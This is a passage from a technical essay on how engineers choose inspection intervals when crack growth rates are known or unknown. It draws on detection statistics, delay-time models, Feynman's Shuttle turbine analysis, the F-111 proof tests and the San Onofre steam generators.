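Suppose that 5% of possible cracks in the pump shaft are in a place the ultrasonic beam does not reach, and inspectors miss about 5.3% of the rest through momentary lapses. One inspection still misses 10% overall. Two inspections miss about 5.3%, and even ten would miss 5%, because the beam never reaches those cracks. If *q* is the chance of missing a particular crack, the share missed twice is the average of *q*² over all the cracks, which equals the square of the average *q* plus the variance of *q*. For a given average, a second inspection therefore helps less when the cracks differ more in how hard they are to find.

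A Department of Defense handbook illustrates the point with a barrel of red and green apples. If five people look at the same apple and agree that it is red, they know no more about the rest of the barrel than the first person did. The handbook concludes that repeated inspections of a part in service "provide no further information about its fitness for service". This is too strong, because an inspector who misses a crack on Monday when tired may find it on Tuesday, and in the pump example the second inspection nearly halves the misses. But the conclusion is a good warning against multiplying percentages without asking why inspectors miss things.

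Inspectors also differ consistently in what they find. In the Federal Highway Administration's study, those who found small, detailed defects on one bridge tended to find them on others, so the inspectors who missed them presumably tended to do so repeatedly. Sending the same person back, as Arkansas did in 2020, therefore gives less protection than sending someone else. Using a different method, or placing a probe on the other end of the shaft, gives even more protection because it removes other causes of missed defects. Crack growth between inspections can also help, since larger cracks are usually easier to find, and this matters when engineers calculate an inspection interval.

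### False alarms

Inspectors can find more cracks by reporting weaker signals, but they will also report more scratches, edges and harmless variations in the metal as cracks. A high detection rate alone therefore doesn't make an inspection useful.

False alarms can outnumber real finds even when the inspection is fairly good. Take the Department of Defense's example of 10,000 parts, 30 of which are defective. The inspection finds 90% of the defects and correctly passes 90% of the sound parts:

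| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspector reports a defect | 27 | 997 | 1,024 |
| Inspector passes the part | 3 | 8,973 | 8,976 |

Fewer than 3% of the reported defects are real. Each of the other 997 reports may mean stopping a machine, taking it apart and perhaps damaging it. After dozens of false alarms in a row, people may become slower to believe the next one.

In the bottom row, 99.97% of the parts that pass are sound, but 99.7% of all parts were sound before inspection, and selecting parts at random would give that same 99.7%. The inspection cuts the share of defective parts about ninefold, from 0.3% to 0.03%. Calculating the 0.03% requires knowing the 0.3%. An operator who does not know the failure mechanism usually has no good estimate of how many parts have the defect, and so cannot turn a clean result into a probability that the part is sound.

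A trial should therefore measure false alarms along with detection. The Department of Defense recommends at least 100 independent opportunities for a false alarm to show a rate below 1%, and at least 1,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. Software that searches images has far more opportunities for false alarms. If it wrongly flags one pixel in a thousand, an image of several hundred thousand pixels will contain hundreds of false alarms, unless the software also takes account of neighbouring pixels.

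### Defects unlike those in the trial

Everything so far has assumed that the cracks in the trial resemble the ones in the machine. A measured curve applies only to the kind of defect tested, in the kind of place tested, under similar conditions. In a Department of Defense example, an analyst combined results from four different engine disks. The average curve gave an *a*₉₀/₉₅ of 132 thousandths of an inch, about 3.4 millimetres, but did not describe any of the four disks.

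Small differences between trial specimens and the parts inspected in service can affect the result. In penetrant inspection, inspectors coat a part with a fluorescent liquid that seeps into surface cracks and shows up under ultraviolet light. Machining can smear metal over a crack and keep the liquid out. Specimen makers sometimes load a finished specimen again to reopen the crack. If inspectors normally examine freshly machined parts, this makes cracks easier to find in the trial than on the job.

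The nuclear industry learned to distrust general claims about inspection capability in the 1970s and 1980s, when several teams inspected the same test pieces with ultrasound. Their results varied so much that they undermined confidence in the method, according to *Safety Benefits of Risk-Informed In-Service Inspection* (ENIQ, 2024). The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) grew out of that experience. Qualification means assessing whether a particular combination of equipment, procedure and people can do a particular inspection. In Europe, the evidence normally combines trials on test pieces with a technical justification, which is a written argument from physics and past results.

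Even a capable method fails if inspectors use it in the wrong place. ENIQ describes a US code requirement to examine the outside surface of certain pipes, although most of the degradation in such pipes starts on the inside. Inspectors following it would see a crack that started inside only after it had grown through the wall. In another case, the code required inspectors to examine a weld and a narrow strip beside it, but some cracks started just beyond the strip, so a high probability of detection inside the prescribed area would not have helped to find them.

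European nuclear practice sorts inspections into three groups by what the operator knows about the defect.

- **Specified defects** are of a kind that operators have already found in the component or in similar ones. Engineers know roughly where they occur, which way they run and what they look like, so they can make realistic specimens. The crack in the pump shaft belongs here.
- **Postulated defects** have not appeared, but engineers can predict them from the loads, materials and surroundings. For the pump, one example would be a fatigue crack at a sharp corner elsewhere on the shaft. The specimens are then only as realistic as the prediction.
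- **Unspecified defects** have no identified mechanism behind them. Inspectors are looking for whatever might be there, and no one can make a specimen of it.

When the defect is unspecified, engineers have to choose stand-ins to test. They might test whether the ultrasonic method finds flat cracks of several sizes and orientations throughout the part of the shaft that the beam covers. If the results are good, the operator may claim that the inspection would probably find a similar crack above a stated size in that region, but not that it has a 90% probability of detecting "any defect", because nobody knows how closely the real defect would resemble the stand-ins. Testing more varied stand-ins broadens the claim, and quoting the result for the one that is hardest to detect is safer than quoting the average. The inspection would still miss some damage, such as a loss of toughness in steel that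 has no crack to reflect the beam.

Nuclear plant operators inspect some components in which nobody expects a defect. ENIQ's *Benchmark of Risk-Informed In-Service Inspection Approaches* (2026) covers five components of a pressurised water reactor that has run since 1983. Engineers identified no degradation mechanism for two tanks of borated water or for the pressuriser, the vessel that controls reactor coolant pressure. But a large break in the pressuriser would cause a major loss of coolant, and several of the five components were important enough that operators would inspect them as a matter of course.

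According to ENIQ, such inspections are meant to find flaws that could affect safety and to check that the design assumptions remain true. They add protection in case the designers overlooked something. The operator of the reactor vessel also has a design analysis, material selection and years of experience to support the belief that the vessel is not degrading. The pump engineer, however, has an unexplained crack, which is evidence that at least one of the design assumptions was wrong.

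## Calculating an interval when the growth rate is known

An engineer can calculate how often to inspect a part from the smallest crack that inspectors reliably find, the crack size at which the part breaks, and how fast a crack grows from the first size to the second. Nearly every number in this calculation depends on knowing the failure mechanism.

### From crack size to operating time

For fatigue cracks in metal, engineers commonly use the Paris law, which bears the name of the engineer Paul Paris. It gives the growth of a crack in one load cycle:

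d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)ᵐ, where Δ*K* = *Y*Δσ√(π*a*)

Here *a* is the crack length, *N* is the number of cycles, and Δσ is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. The geometry factor *Y* accounts for the shape of the part and the position of the crack. Δ*K* measures how severely each cycle loads the metal at the crack's tip. The constants *C* and *m* come from laboratory tests on the metal. Because Δ*K* increases with crack length, a crack grows faster as it gets longer.

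When *m* is 3, adding up the growth from a detectable length *a*₁ to a critical length *a*₂ gives

*N* = 2(1/√*a*₁ − 1/√*a*₂) / (*C*(*Y*Δσ√π)³)

Take an imaginary part with a *C* of 10⁻¹⁰ (for lengths in metres and stresses in megapascals), a stress range of 100 megapascals and a *Y* of 1. Inspectors can find a 2-millimetre crack, and the part breaks at 25 millimetres. The warning period is then about 57,600 cycles. If three inspections must fall within it, the interval is 19,200 cycles. Changing the inputs gives these results:

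| Change | Warning period (cycles) | Interval for three inspections |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57,600 | 19,200 |
| Stress range 25% higher | 29,500 | 9,800 |
| Inspectors can find only 5 mm cracks | 28,100 | 9,400 |
| Both of these | 14,400 | 4,800 |
| Part breaks at 50 mm | 64,300 | 21,400 |

A stress 25% higher than assumed nearly halves the warning period, because the crack's growth rate is proportional to the cube of the stress. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, since a more heavily loaded part also breaks at a shorter crack length. Doubling the critical length extends the warning period by only 12%, because a long crack grows quickly. The crack spends about half of the warning period growing from 2 to 5 millimetres, so a probe that detects smaller cracks may lengthen the period more than a tougher metal would.

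An engineer who made both errors would still inspect every 19,200 cycles, although the real warning period was 14,400 cycles. A crack could become detectable and break the part between two inspections.

The formula also assumes a single crack, but nearby cracks can change one another's growth. In a report to the FAA (2023), a working group of manufacturers and airlines said this matters most once a part is old enough for repeat inspections, when the cracks are larger. All the members agreed that the FAA's guidance should mention the problem. Four airlines also wanted a section on setting intervals, but the manufacturers opposed this, partly because they considered it outside the group's task.

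The engineer with the cracked pump shaft could look up *C* and *m* for the steel, but corrosion may have changed how the crack grows. The engineer also does not know the stress range, the peak load that sets the critical length, or what counts as a cycle. Suppose the shaft had the same 57,600 cycles left as the imaginary part. They would last 38 minutes if the damaging load comes with every turn, at 1,500 turns a minute, but 39 years if it comes only when the pump starts, four times a day.

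### Two inspections or three

The FAA's *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2012) covers airplane types in which fatigue has already proved dangerous. For a part with no second load path, the FAA calculates the inspection interval by dividing the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical size by at least 2.0, so that inspectors have at least two chances to find it. The US Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) also uses half the growth time. General industrial maintenance conventionally uses half the warning period, according to the trade site Reliabilityweb.

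The margin mainly allows for errors in the calculation. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, a section of an Air Force design handbook, requires a structure to survive longer than the planned interval because analysis and laboratory tests may not capture everything that affects crack growth in service. In one AFGROW example, inspections are 10,000 flight hours apart and damage must not become critical within 20,000 hours.

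If the interval is half the warning period, the worst case is a crack that becomes detectable just after an inspection. The next inspection then comes halfway through the warning period, and the one after that comes just as the crack reaches its critical length. Dividing the warning period by three instead leaves at least a third of it for repair after the second inspection. The extra inspection is most useful where repairs take a long time to arrange.

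The first inspection needs a separate calculation, because the part starts with whatever flaws manufacturing left in it. The US Air Force assumes an initial flaw in the worst place and sets the inspection threshold at half the time that flaw would take to grow to critical size. The FAA accepts several methods but expects the threshold to be consistent with service experience. If operators have found cracks at 5,000 hours, the threshold should be well below 5,000, even if the analysis gives a later one.

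After a clean inspection, the US Air Force assumes that a flaw just below the reliably detectable size remains. In the imaginary part, each clean inspection therefore resets the assumed crack to 2 millimetres and justifies another 19,200 cycles. Ten clean inspections in a row don't justify a longer interval. The Air Force also tracks how each aircraft is flown and shortens the interval for those flown harder than the designers assumed.

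If a crack grows too fast for any practical inspection interval, even with a more sensitive detection method, the FAA calls for replacing or modifying the part.

### When warning periods vary

A factory may have hundreds of parts that fail in different ways, and nobody is likely to calculate crack growth for each. The delay-time model instead treats the warning period statistically. In the model, defects arise at random times, and each has its own warning period, called its delay time. A. H. Christer first described the idea in 1976 for building maintenance, and *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plant.

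Suppose that inspectors never miss a defect, that defects are equally likely to arise at any time, and that *F*(*t*) is the chance that a warning period is shorter than *t*. A defect that arises a time *t* before the next inspection will cause a failure first with probability *F*(*t*). With inspections every *T* months, the share of defects that escape to failure is the average of *F*(*t*) over the interval:

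escape share = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *F*(*t*) d*t*

If inspectors can miss defects, some of those present at an inspection survive to the next one, or to failure.

Suppose a machine's defects always become detectable 12 months before they cause a failure. Inspectors come every four months and have an 80% chance of finding a detectable defect each time. Three inspections fall within the 12 months, so if the misses are independent, the chance that inspectors miss a defect all three times is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

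Now suppose the warning period is really three months. A quarter of defects arise in the first month after an inspection and cause a failure before the next one. The other three-quarters get one inspection, which misses 20% of them. The chance that a defect escapes detection is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40%. The programme lets through fifty times as many defects with the same inspection quality and frequency.

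The inspection record would not reveal the mistake for some time. If ten such machines each developed a defect about once in ten years, inspectors would make 300 visits over a decade and about ten defects would arise. With a 12-month warning period, they would find nearly all ten. With a three-month period, they would find about six, and the other four would cause failures. The more dangerous programme would therefore record slightly more clean inspections, because inspectors would find fewer defects. Even with the three-month period, an operator with one machine would have about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without a failure.

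The sizes of the defects found may give an earlier clue. If many are already close to critical size, they are probably growing faster than expected. The FAA describes using crack sizes, inspections that found no cracks, and the airplanes' time in service together to judge whether an inspection programme works.

An average warning period can mislead too. If half of the defects give 21 months' warning and half give three, the average is still 12 months, but about 20% escape detection. *Inspection Interval for Maximum Future Reliability Using the Delay Time Model* (Cerone, 1990) gives an example in which warning periods vary widely and average two time units, taken here as years. Even with inspectors who miss nothing, four well-timed inspections over eight years raise the chance of avoiding failure only from 40% to 69%. The inspections are about 20 months apart, less than the average warning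 period, but many defects give much less warning than the average.

### Fitting the model to maintenance records

Nobody normally sees a warning period begin, so engineers have to infer its length. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* describes two ways to do this. In the one Christer and Waller used, a technician who repairs a failure estimates how long ago an inspection could first have found the defect. If an inspection found the defect before failure, the technician also estimates how much longer the machine could have run before a repair was essential, and adds the two times. Technicians have the damaged part in front of them, but they find these questions difficult, and early surveys produced confusion and mistakes.

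The alternative is to use records of failures and defects found at inspections. A perfect inspection clears every defect, so a failure the next day must come from a defect that gave less than a day's warning. As the days pass, defects with longer warning periods also have time to cause failures, so the failure rate rises. The shape of the rise indicates how the warning periods vary. Software finds the defect rate, detection rate and range of warning periods that make the recorded counts most probable.

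Christer, Wang and colleagues did this in *Modelling maintenance practice of production plant using the delay-time concept* for a copper company's extrusion press, which mechanics inspected weekly. Wang reports that, in the best fit, about 55% of defects gave no warning. On that estimate, even a perfect daily inspection would leave more than half of the defects to cause failures. Weekly maintenance still seems to have been worthwhile, since a separate company study found that downtime had fallen from 7.8% to 5.8%.

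The press, unlike the pump shaft, failed often enough to produce data. The fit put the chance of detecting a defect at 90%, but the standard error was about three and a half times the estimate, so the records gave almost no information about how well the inspectors performed. Quoting only the 90% would be very misleading, and a judge should ask for the uncertainty in every fitted value.

These models are also usually designed to reduce cost or downtime, so the intervals they produce can be unsuitable for a safety case. Wang describes a hospital that checked its infusion pumps every six months. For one type, the most common fault was in the pressure sensor, with an average warning period of about 57 days. The model gave an inspection interval of about 30 days, based on costs of £15 for an inspection and £2,000 for a failure. But if sensor defects arise evenly over time and technicians miss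 none, about 22% would still cause a failure before the next 30-day check, compared with 70% under the old schedule. The hospital staff found the cost of a failure extremely difficult to estimate, because a pump might fail while a patient needed it. A higher estimate would have shortened the interval.

The basic model also assumes that defects arise at a steady average rate, that their warning periods don't depend on when they arise, and that inspectors find every defect. Wang reports that almost none of the case studies supported the assumption of perfect inspection. Later versions relax some of these assumptions, for example by letting defects become more frequent as a machine ages. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) notes that most analyses also treat a repaired system as good as new, and allows for repairs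 that leave it between new and its previous condition. These refinements don't protect the operator if the machine starts to fail in a way the records don't include.

### Missed defects and mistaken beliefs

An operator may watch a machine continuously and stop it for a closer look only when the readings seem suspicious. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022) studies when to order that inspection if it costs money and may miss a fault. A clean result lowers the chance of a fault but doesn't rule it out, so the operator has to keep watching and may need to inspect again. The model leaves out false alarms for simplicity.

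Youngblood and Fleming (2026), in *Traditional Markovian Modeling vs. Cumulative Damage Modeling*, simulate the actual damage to a component separately from the damage staff perceive at an inspection and the damage staff estimate between inspections. Staff use the estimated damage to decide when to inspect and the perceived damage to decide whether to repair, and both can be wrong.

Youngblood and Fleming simulated components that suffered steady wear and occasional shocks. With about 80 inspections at random times, nearly 10% of the components failed. When staff instead inspected and renewed a component once its estimated damage reached a set level, only about 1% failed, with far fewer inspections. In this run, the estimated damage equaled the actual damage. The staff knew when each shock had occurred and how fast the steady wear was proceeding, so the result shows the benefit of accurate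 knowledge but doesn't test how much harm a mistaken belief would cause.

That harm could be large. If staff don't know about a source of damage, they will leave it out of their estimate, and the estimate may stay below the level that triggers an inspection until the component breaks. Under a fixed schedule, someone would at least have inspected the component.

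## Choosing an interval when the growth rate is unknown

An engineer who doesn't know the growth rate cannot calculate an inspection interval from crack sizes, but must still choose one. Operators usually turn to other evidence, and may argue that similar parts have lasted longer, that the system has run for years without failing, or that it has just survived a heavier load than it will normally meet. They may also offer to run it gently, or to inspect often at first and less often later. Any of these can support an interval, but each depends on an assumption about the failure that may be as hard to check as the growth rate.

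### Parts that have lasted so far

Inspectors found cracks in many of the second-stage turbine blades that helped drive the high-pressure fuel pumps in the Space Shuttle's main engines. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman traced how NASA decided how long the blades could stay in service.

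NASA started from a civil aviation rule that allowed an engine to run for a given time if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failing. The obvious samples were the fleet leaders. Feynman pointed out that if several other engines failed early, the two that lasted might be unusual. He thought the limit should be half the life of the samples that failed soonest.

NASA replaced pumps and other parts so often that it applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. It also had to compare running at different power levels, because earlier flights had mostly used 104% of the engine's rated power and heavier payloads were going to need 109%, called full power. Material data suggested that blades took about twice as long to crack at 104%, so NASA counted two seconds at 104% as one second at full power. Feynman notes that nobody had studied the uncertainty this introduced.

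In these units, inspectors found the earliest crack at 1,375 seconds, and NASA made that the limit for all second-stage blades. But the crack could have started at any time after the last inspection without cracks, at 1,100 seconds, and later experiments showed cracks at 1,150. About two-thirds of the blade sets that ran past 1,375 seconds in tests had cracks.

The 1,375-second limit seemed cautious to its defenders because it was less than half the 3,800 seconds that one turbine had run without a crack. However, two other turbines had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them.

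Halving the last clean time would have given a limit of 550 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that limit would have covered two missions at 104% power but only one at full power. The limit of 1,375 seconds covered five missions at 104% power and two at full power. Feynman remarks that it was important to keep the limit high, because Challenger was to fly with an engine that would be very close to it by the end of the flight.

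The last argument for the blades was that inspection would make them safe. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure, but if only a broken blade counted, no engine had yet failed. On this argument, cracking would be "merely a maintenance problem" because cracks took time to grow into fractures, so mechanics could inspect every blade, replace any that had cracked and fly the rest.

Feynman concedes that this "may in fact be true", but objects that nobody knew whether cracks always grew too slowly to break a blade within one mission. The evidence was that three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken. With no breaks in three runs, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a break in such a run is 63%. Counting each run as six full-power missions would be fairer and gives 18 trials and a limit of about 15% per mission, which is still far too high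 for a crewed spacecraft.

According to Feynman, the FAA was considering rules that would take into account the time a crack takes to grow, but only where engineers had analysed the growth carefully with known models, within a known range of experience, and with thoroughly tested materials. None of these conditions held for the Shuttle engine. Feynman asked whether similar cracks in the engine's oxygen pump came from flaws in the metal, the oxygen around the blades, startup heat, or vibration at certain speeds. Each cause could mean a different growth rate. Engineers later reshaped the fuel-pump blades, treated their surface and insulated them, and the new blades had not cracked when he wrote.

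Feynman also made a more defensible estimate from the service record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, or 500 missions, would bring at least one more surprise, which gives a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Engineers at the manufacturer had estimated the total chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman's guess is rough, but it is based on every recorded failure, whereas the argument from the 3,800-second turbine was based on the best result alone. He found similar reasoning behind NASA's acceptance of eroded O-rings in the booster rockets.

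### Running without failure

Many systems have no failures to count. Suppose a system has come through *n* inspection intervals without failing, and that each interval carries the same unknown chance of failure, *p*, whatever happened in the others. The 95% upper limit on *p* then comes from the same equation as for failed units that all show the same sign:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. A hundred clean intervals support a limit of about 3% on the chance of failure per interval, and a thousand support a limit of about 0.3%.

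To claim that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000 per interval, an operator needs 2,995 clean intervals. One pump inspected four times a year would take almost 750 years to accumulate them. Three hundred pumps would take two and a half years, but they would all need the same kind of shaft, the same loads and the same kind of crack. The engineer with the cracked shaft will have at most four clean intervals by the time the replacement arrives, enough to claim only that the chance of failure is below 53% per interval.

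A cleverer formula doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian inference, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate, they found that after a clean period *t*₀ the chance of getting through a further period *t* is

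*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one clean year, there is therefore a 50% chance of another. An operator who wants a 95% chance of no failure can set an interval only one-nineteenth as long as the clean record, which is 19 days after a clean year. A three-month interval would require 57 months of clean running.

Littlewood and Strigini examined much stronger claims, such as the requirement that critical aircraft systems suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Without prior knowledge, an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give even odds of another billion. A strong prior belief shortens the test, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to claim a median life of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially believe the claim before starting.

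That belief needs evidence too. A company may say that its development method has always worked. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after ten successes in ten projects, the expected chance of success in the next one is 11/12, or about 92%. This is quite good for an ordinary product but far too low for an aircraft's flight controls. Slides by Strigini (2025) show how much a remaining doubt matters. If engineers are 90% sure that the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 million per mission, and it is 1 in 100 if they are wrong, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000.

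### Building confidence in steps

Strigini later helped work out a partial answer, which is to claim safety for a shorter period. An operator who cannot show that a system will be safe for its whole life may be able to show that it will probably be safe for the next few months. If those months pass without an accident, the operator can use that record to support a claim about a longer period.

Aviation arguably already uses each period of operation to justify the next. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. The tests cannot support a claim about all those flights, but they may support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Experience from those months then supports a claim about the next six, with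 a larger fleet.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, quantify this using autonomous vehicles as their example. Assessors first state *P*, their confidence that the system has no design fault capable of causing an accident. They might base it on the quality of the design work and on checks of the software. They do not have to estimate how often a faulty system would fail, because the calculation assumes the most pessimistic value.

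It works as follows. A fault-free system survives any period. Suppose a faulty one had a chance *x* of surviving the past period, and the next period is *k* times as long. Given that the system has survived so far, its chance of getting through the next period is

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*¹⁺ᵏ) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

The method then uses the *x* that makes this chance smallest. A very unreliable faulty system would probably have failed already, and a very reliable one will probably survive, so the worst case is in between. If *P* is 90% and the next period is five times as long as the last, the worst case is a 94% chance of no accident. Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior confidence that supports a 95% chance:

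| Length of next period compared with past clean period | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---:|
| 100 times | 95% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| Equal | 82% |
| One-fifth | 50% |
| One twenty-fifth | 7% |

In the first row, the clean record adds almost nothing, because an operator who wants to look 100 times as far ahead has to start with nearly all the confidence required. It adds more for shorter steps. With even odds that the system is fault-free, a clean record supports a further period one-fifth as long, which is nearly four times as far ahead as Littlewood and Strigini's observer could look. With no prior confidence that the system is fault-free, the method supports no further period.

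If the pump engineer put the probability that the crack is harmless at 50%, a three-month interval would first require 15 months of clean running, which the engineer has no justified way to get. A vehicle company can start with a few test vehicles on quiet roads, but the water company has only one shaft. An unexplained crack also gives little reason to think the probability is as high as 50%.

The risks from successive steps also add up. Each step may carry a 5% risk, but the total over any number of steps can't exceed the initial chance that the system was faulty, which is 10% for a system with a *P* of 90% and 50% for the pump. A decision-maker should therefore consider the total risk as well as the risk in the next step.

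Evidence can also support a shorter period of operation than operators expect if the fleet grows. With a *P* of 92%, a year without accidents supports about five more years for a fixed number of vehicles, but only about a year and a half if a factory has been adding vehicles at a steady rate, because more vehicles are on the road. A single accident invalidates the calculation. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a sufficiently safe vehicle should not be having accidents, but they say that a large fleet will eventually need another method.

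### Ageing and changed use

The 3/*n* limit and the stepwise method both assume that the chance of failure stays the same, but a growing crack makes it rise. Suppose the water company did have 300 identical pumps, and every shaft broke during its second year. At the end of the first year, the company would have 1,200 clean intervals, which would appear to limit the chance of failure to 0.25% per interval, yet all 300 shafts would break within the next four intervals.

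Bishop and colleagues apply their method to design faults, which do not get worse with age. For a part that deteriorates, the relevant record is that of fleet leaders already older than this part will be at the end of the next interval, and of any similar parts that failed early.

A change of use can also make a past record a poor guide, even when nothing wears out. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has driven only in summer, whose record is not a fair sample of winter driving. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that, when they wrote, nobody could measure how demanding a program's surroundings were.

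The old record may still add some confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much for an autonomous vehicle that moves to a new operating area. It assumes 90% confidence that the new area is no more dangerous than the old one, on the grounds that adverse scenarios are less frequent there. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, confidence in the vehicle's safety would be 84.4% without any earlier record. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it to about 89.9%, after which more old evidence adds very little. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related work on vehicles whose software has changed. Their earlier operation can count as evidence of safety if there is reason to think the change was an improvement. A part that has developed a crack has changed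 for the worse, so its earlier operation can't be counted on the same basis.

### Surviving an overload

The US Air Force accepted the F-111, a strike aircraft with swinging wings, after a test structure withstood 16,000 simulated flight hours, which it took as support for a life of 6,000 hours. On 22 December 1969, one of the aircraft lost a wing after about 100 hours. *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) reports that a fatigue crack had started at a manufacturing flaw in the steel fitting on which the wing pivoted. The manufacturer had inspected such fittings with ultrasound, magnetic particles and X-rays, but the part was large and awkwardly shaped, and the flaw lay at an angle that the ultrasound could not detect.

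The Air Force could not reproduce the failure in the laboratory. It grounded the fleet, and from 1970 it put each aircraft through a proof test, which applied loads well above those of ordinary service. Technicians cooled the structure to −40 °C and bent the wings to their design limits, 7.33 g in one direction and 2.4 g in the other. They had tested 340 aircraft by February 1972.

The cold matters because it makes steel less tough. A part breaks when a crack reaches the length

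*a* = (1/π)(*K* / (*Y*σ))²

where σ is the stress, *Y* is the geometry factor and *K* is the toughness. Lower toughness or higher stress makes the breaking length shorter. A part that survives the test cannot contain a crack as long as the one that would have broken it under test conditions, and in warmer air or at lower load it can tolerate a longer one. The difference between the two lengths is the margin for further flying.

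The hypothetical part in the crack growth calculation breaks in service when its crack reaches 25 millimetres. If the cold reduces the part's toughness by 30% and the test applies the highest service stress, any crack longer than about 12 millimetres will break it. A crack just short of that would survive the test and need about 9,700 cycles to grow to 25 millimetres. An ultrasonic inspection that reliably found 2-millimetre cracks gave 57,600 cycles before the part would break.

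A proof test is therefore a coarse inspection, but it loads a large part of the structure at once, including places that nobody thought to examine, and no inspector can overlook the result. AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations* says the Air Force accepted the method because other techniques could not reliably detect cracks close to the critical size.

But the 9,700 cycles depended on a known growth rate. Passing the test shows only that any crack is below a certain size, and the operator still has to know how fast a crack of that size would grow. Lincoln says the number of safe flight hours can then "be easily determined". Engineers could do this for the F-111 because they knew the danger was fatigue in one particular steel. AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF* calls the study of that steel after the accident the largest investigation of a single material ever.

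An unusually tough part can survive a proof test with a longer crack. AFGROW therefore requires the highest plausible toughness when calculating the longest crack that might remain, although engineers normally assume a low toughness to be safe. If the hypothetical part were 15% tougher in the cold than expected, it could pass the test with a 16-millimetre crack. If the part still broke at 25 millimetres in service, 5,500 cycles would remain.

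Lincoln says the Air Force repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours, while AFGROW gives 1,000. Eleven aircraft suffered major failures during testing, and according to Lincoln, each would otherwise have failed in service earlier than the fatigue tests had indicated. The Air Force treated each failure as if it had happened in flight, inspecting the rest of the fleet and modifying it where necessary. These failures are much stronger evidence for the test than a series of passes would have been, and they showed that the 1969 accident was not an isolated case.

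A load test has to suit the kind of damage suspected. When hydrogen became trapped in the landing gear of the C-141 transport during refurbishment, the Air Force held the gear under a steady load for 500 hours so that any cracks would start and grow until the part broke, because a brief pull might have missed them. The Elba Comet had passed a pressure test at a third above working pressure. Even in an ideal test at that pressure, a cabin with a crack more than half the critical length could have passed, and nobody knew how many flights the crack would take to reach the critical length.

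An overload can also damage a sound part. Watters's *Strain Surveys of Fuel Flow Vent Hole Number 13* examines two places on the F-111 wing fitting where the cold test permanently stretches the steel. Both have cracked in service, though the test may not be the cause, because both places also concentrate stress in normal flight. AFGROW describes proof tests of major airframe parts as generally a last resort, used to allow restricted flying until engineers can modify the structure.

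A proof test of the pump would twist the shaft harder than it is ever twisted in service. The engineer doesn't know which load produced the crack, and so doesn't know what load to apply or how long passing the test would justify running the pump. Failing the test would also destroy the company's only shaft. That might still be better than having it break on the hottest day of the year, if the company could arrange another water supply for the test.

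### Running at lower load

If damage comes from load, reducing the load should slow it. In the crack growth example, where growth depends on the cube of the stress, cutting the stress by 30% slows growth to about a third of its former rate. An operator who does not know the mechanism can't be sure that reducing the load will have a similar effect.

The San Onofre nuclear plant in California is an unusually well-studied case of this problem. Southern California Edison had replaced the steam generators in its two reactors, Unit 2 and Unit 3. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils the water around them. On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked after 11 months of operation. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against one another and that eight no longer met the strength requirements. At a public meeting held by the US nuclear regulator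 (NRC, 2012), Edison's engineers said that no steam generator of this style had shown such wear in service before.

Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling, after about two years with its new generators. Edison said that the unit had passed a full inspection and could have restarted under its licence, but that the company chose to wait until it understood what had happened in Unit 3. This was surely right, because the requirements Unit 2 had met dated from before anyone knew about the new kind of wear.

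Edison attributed the wear to fluid elastic instability, in which flow past the tubes makes them vibrate so strongly that they hit one another. It blamed the flow conditions and tube supports that failed to damp the vibration. Researchers had known of the phenomenon since the 1970s and had more recently produced it in test rigs. Engineers had believed that a design with enough protection against vibration in one direction would have ample margin in the other. An NRC official asked whether the designers had known about the research, and Edison put off a full answer until it finished investigating the cause.

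Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for 150 days, then shut it down and inspect the tubes. Supporters could reasonably argue that a large enough reduction in power might stop the wear altogether, because this type of vibration starts when the flow passes a critical speed. Edison had also brought in three of the manufacturer's competitors to check the analysis, along with academics who had done some of the original research. The 150-day period was also less than half the time Unit 3 had run before it leaked.

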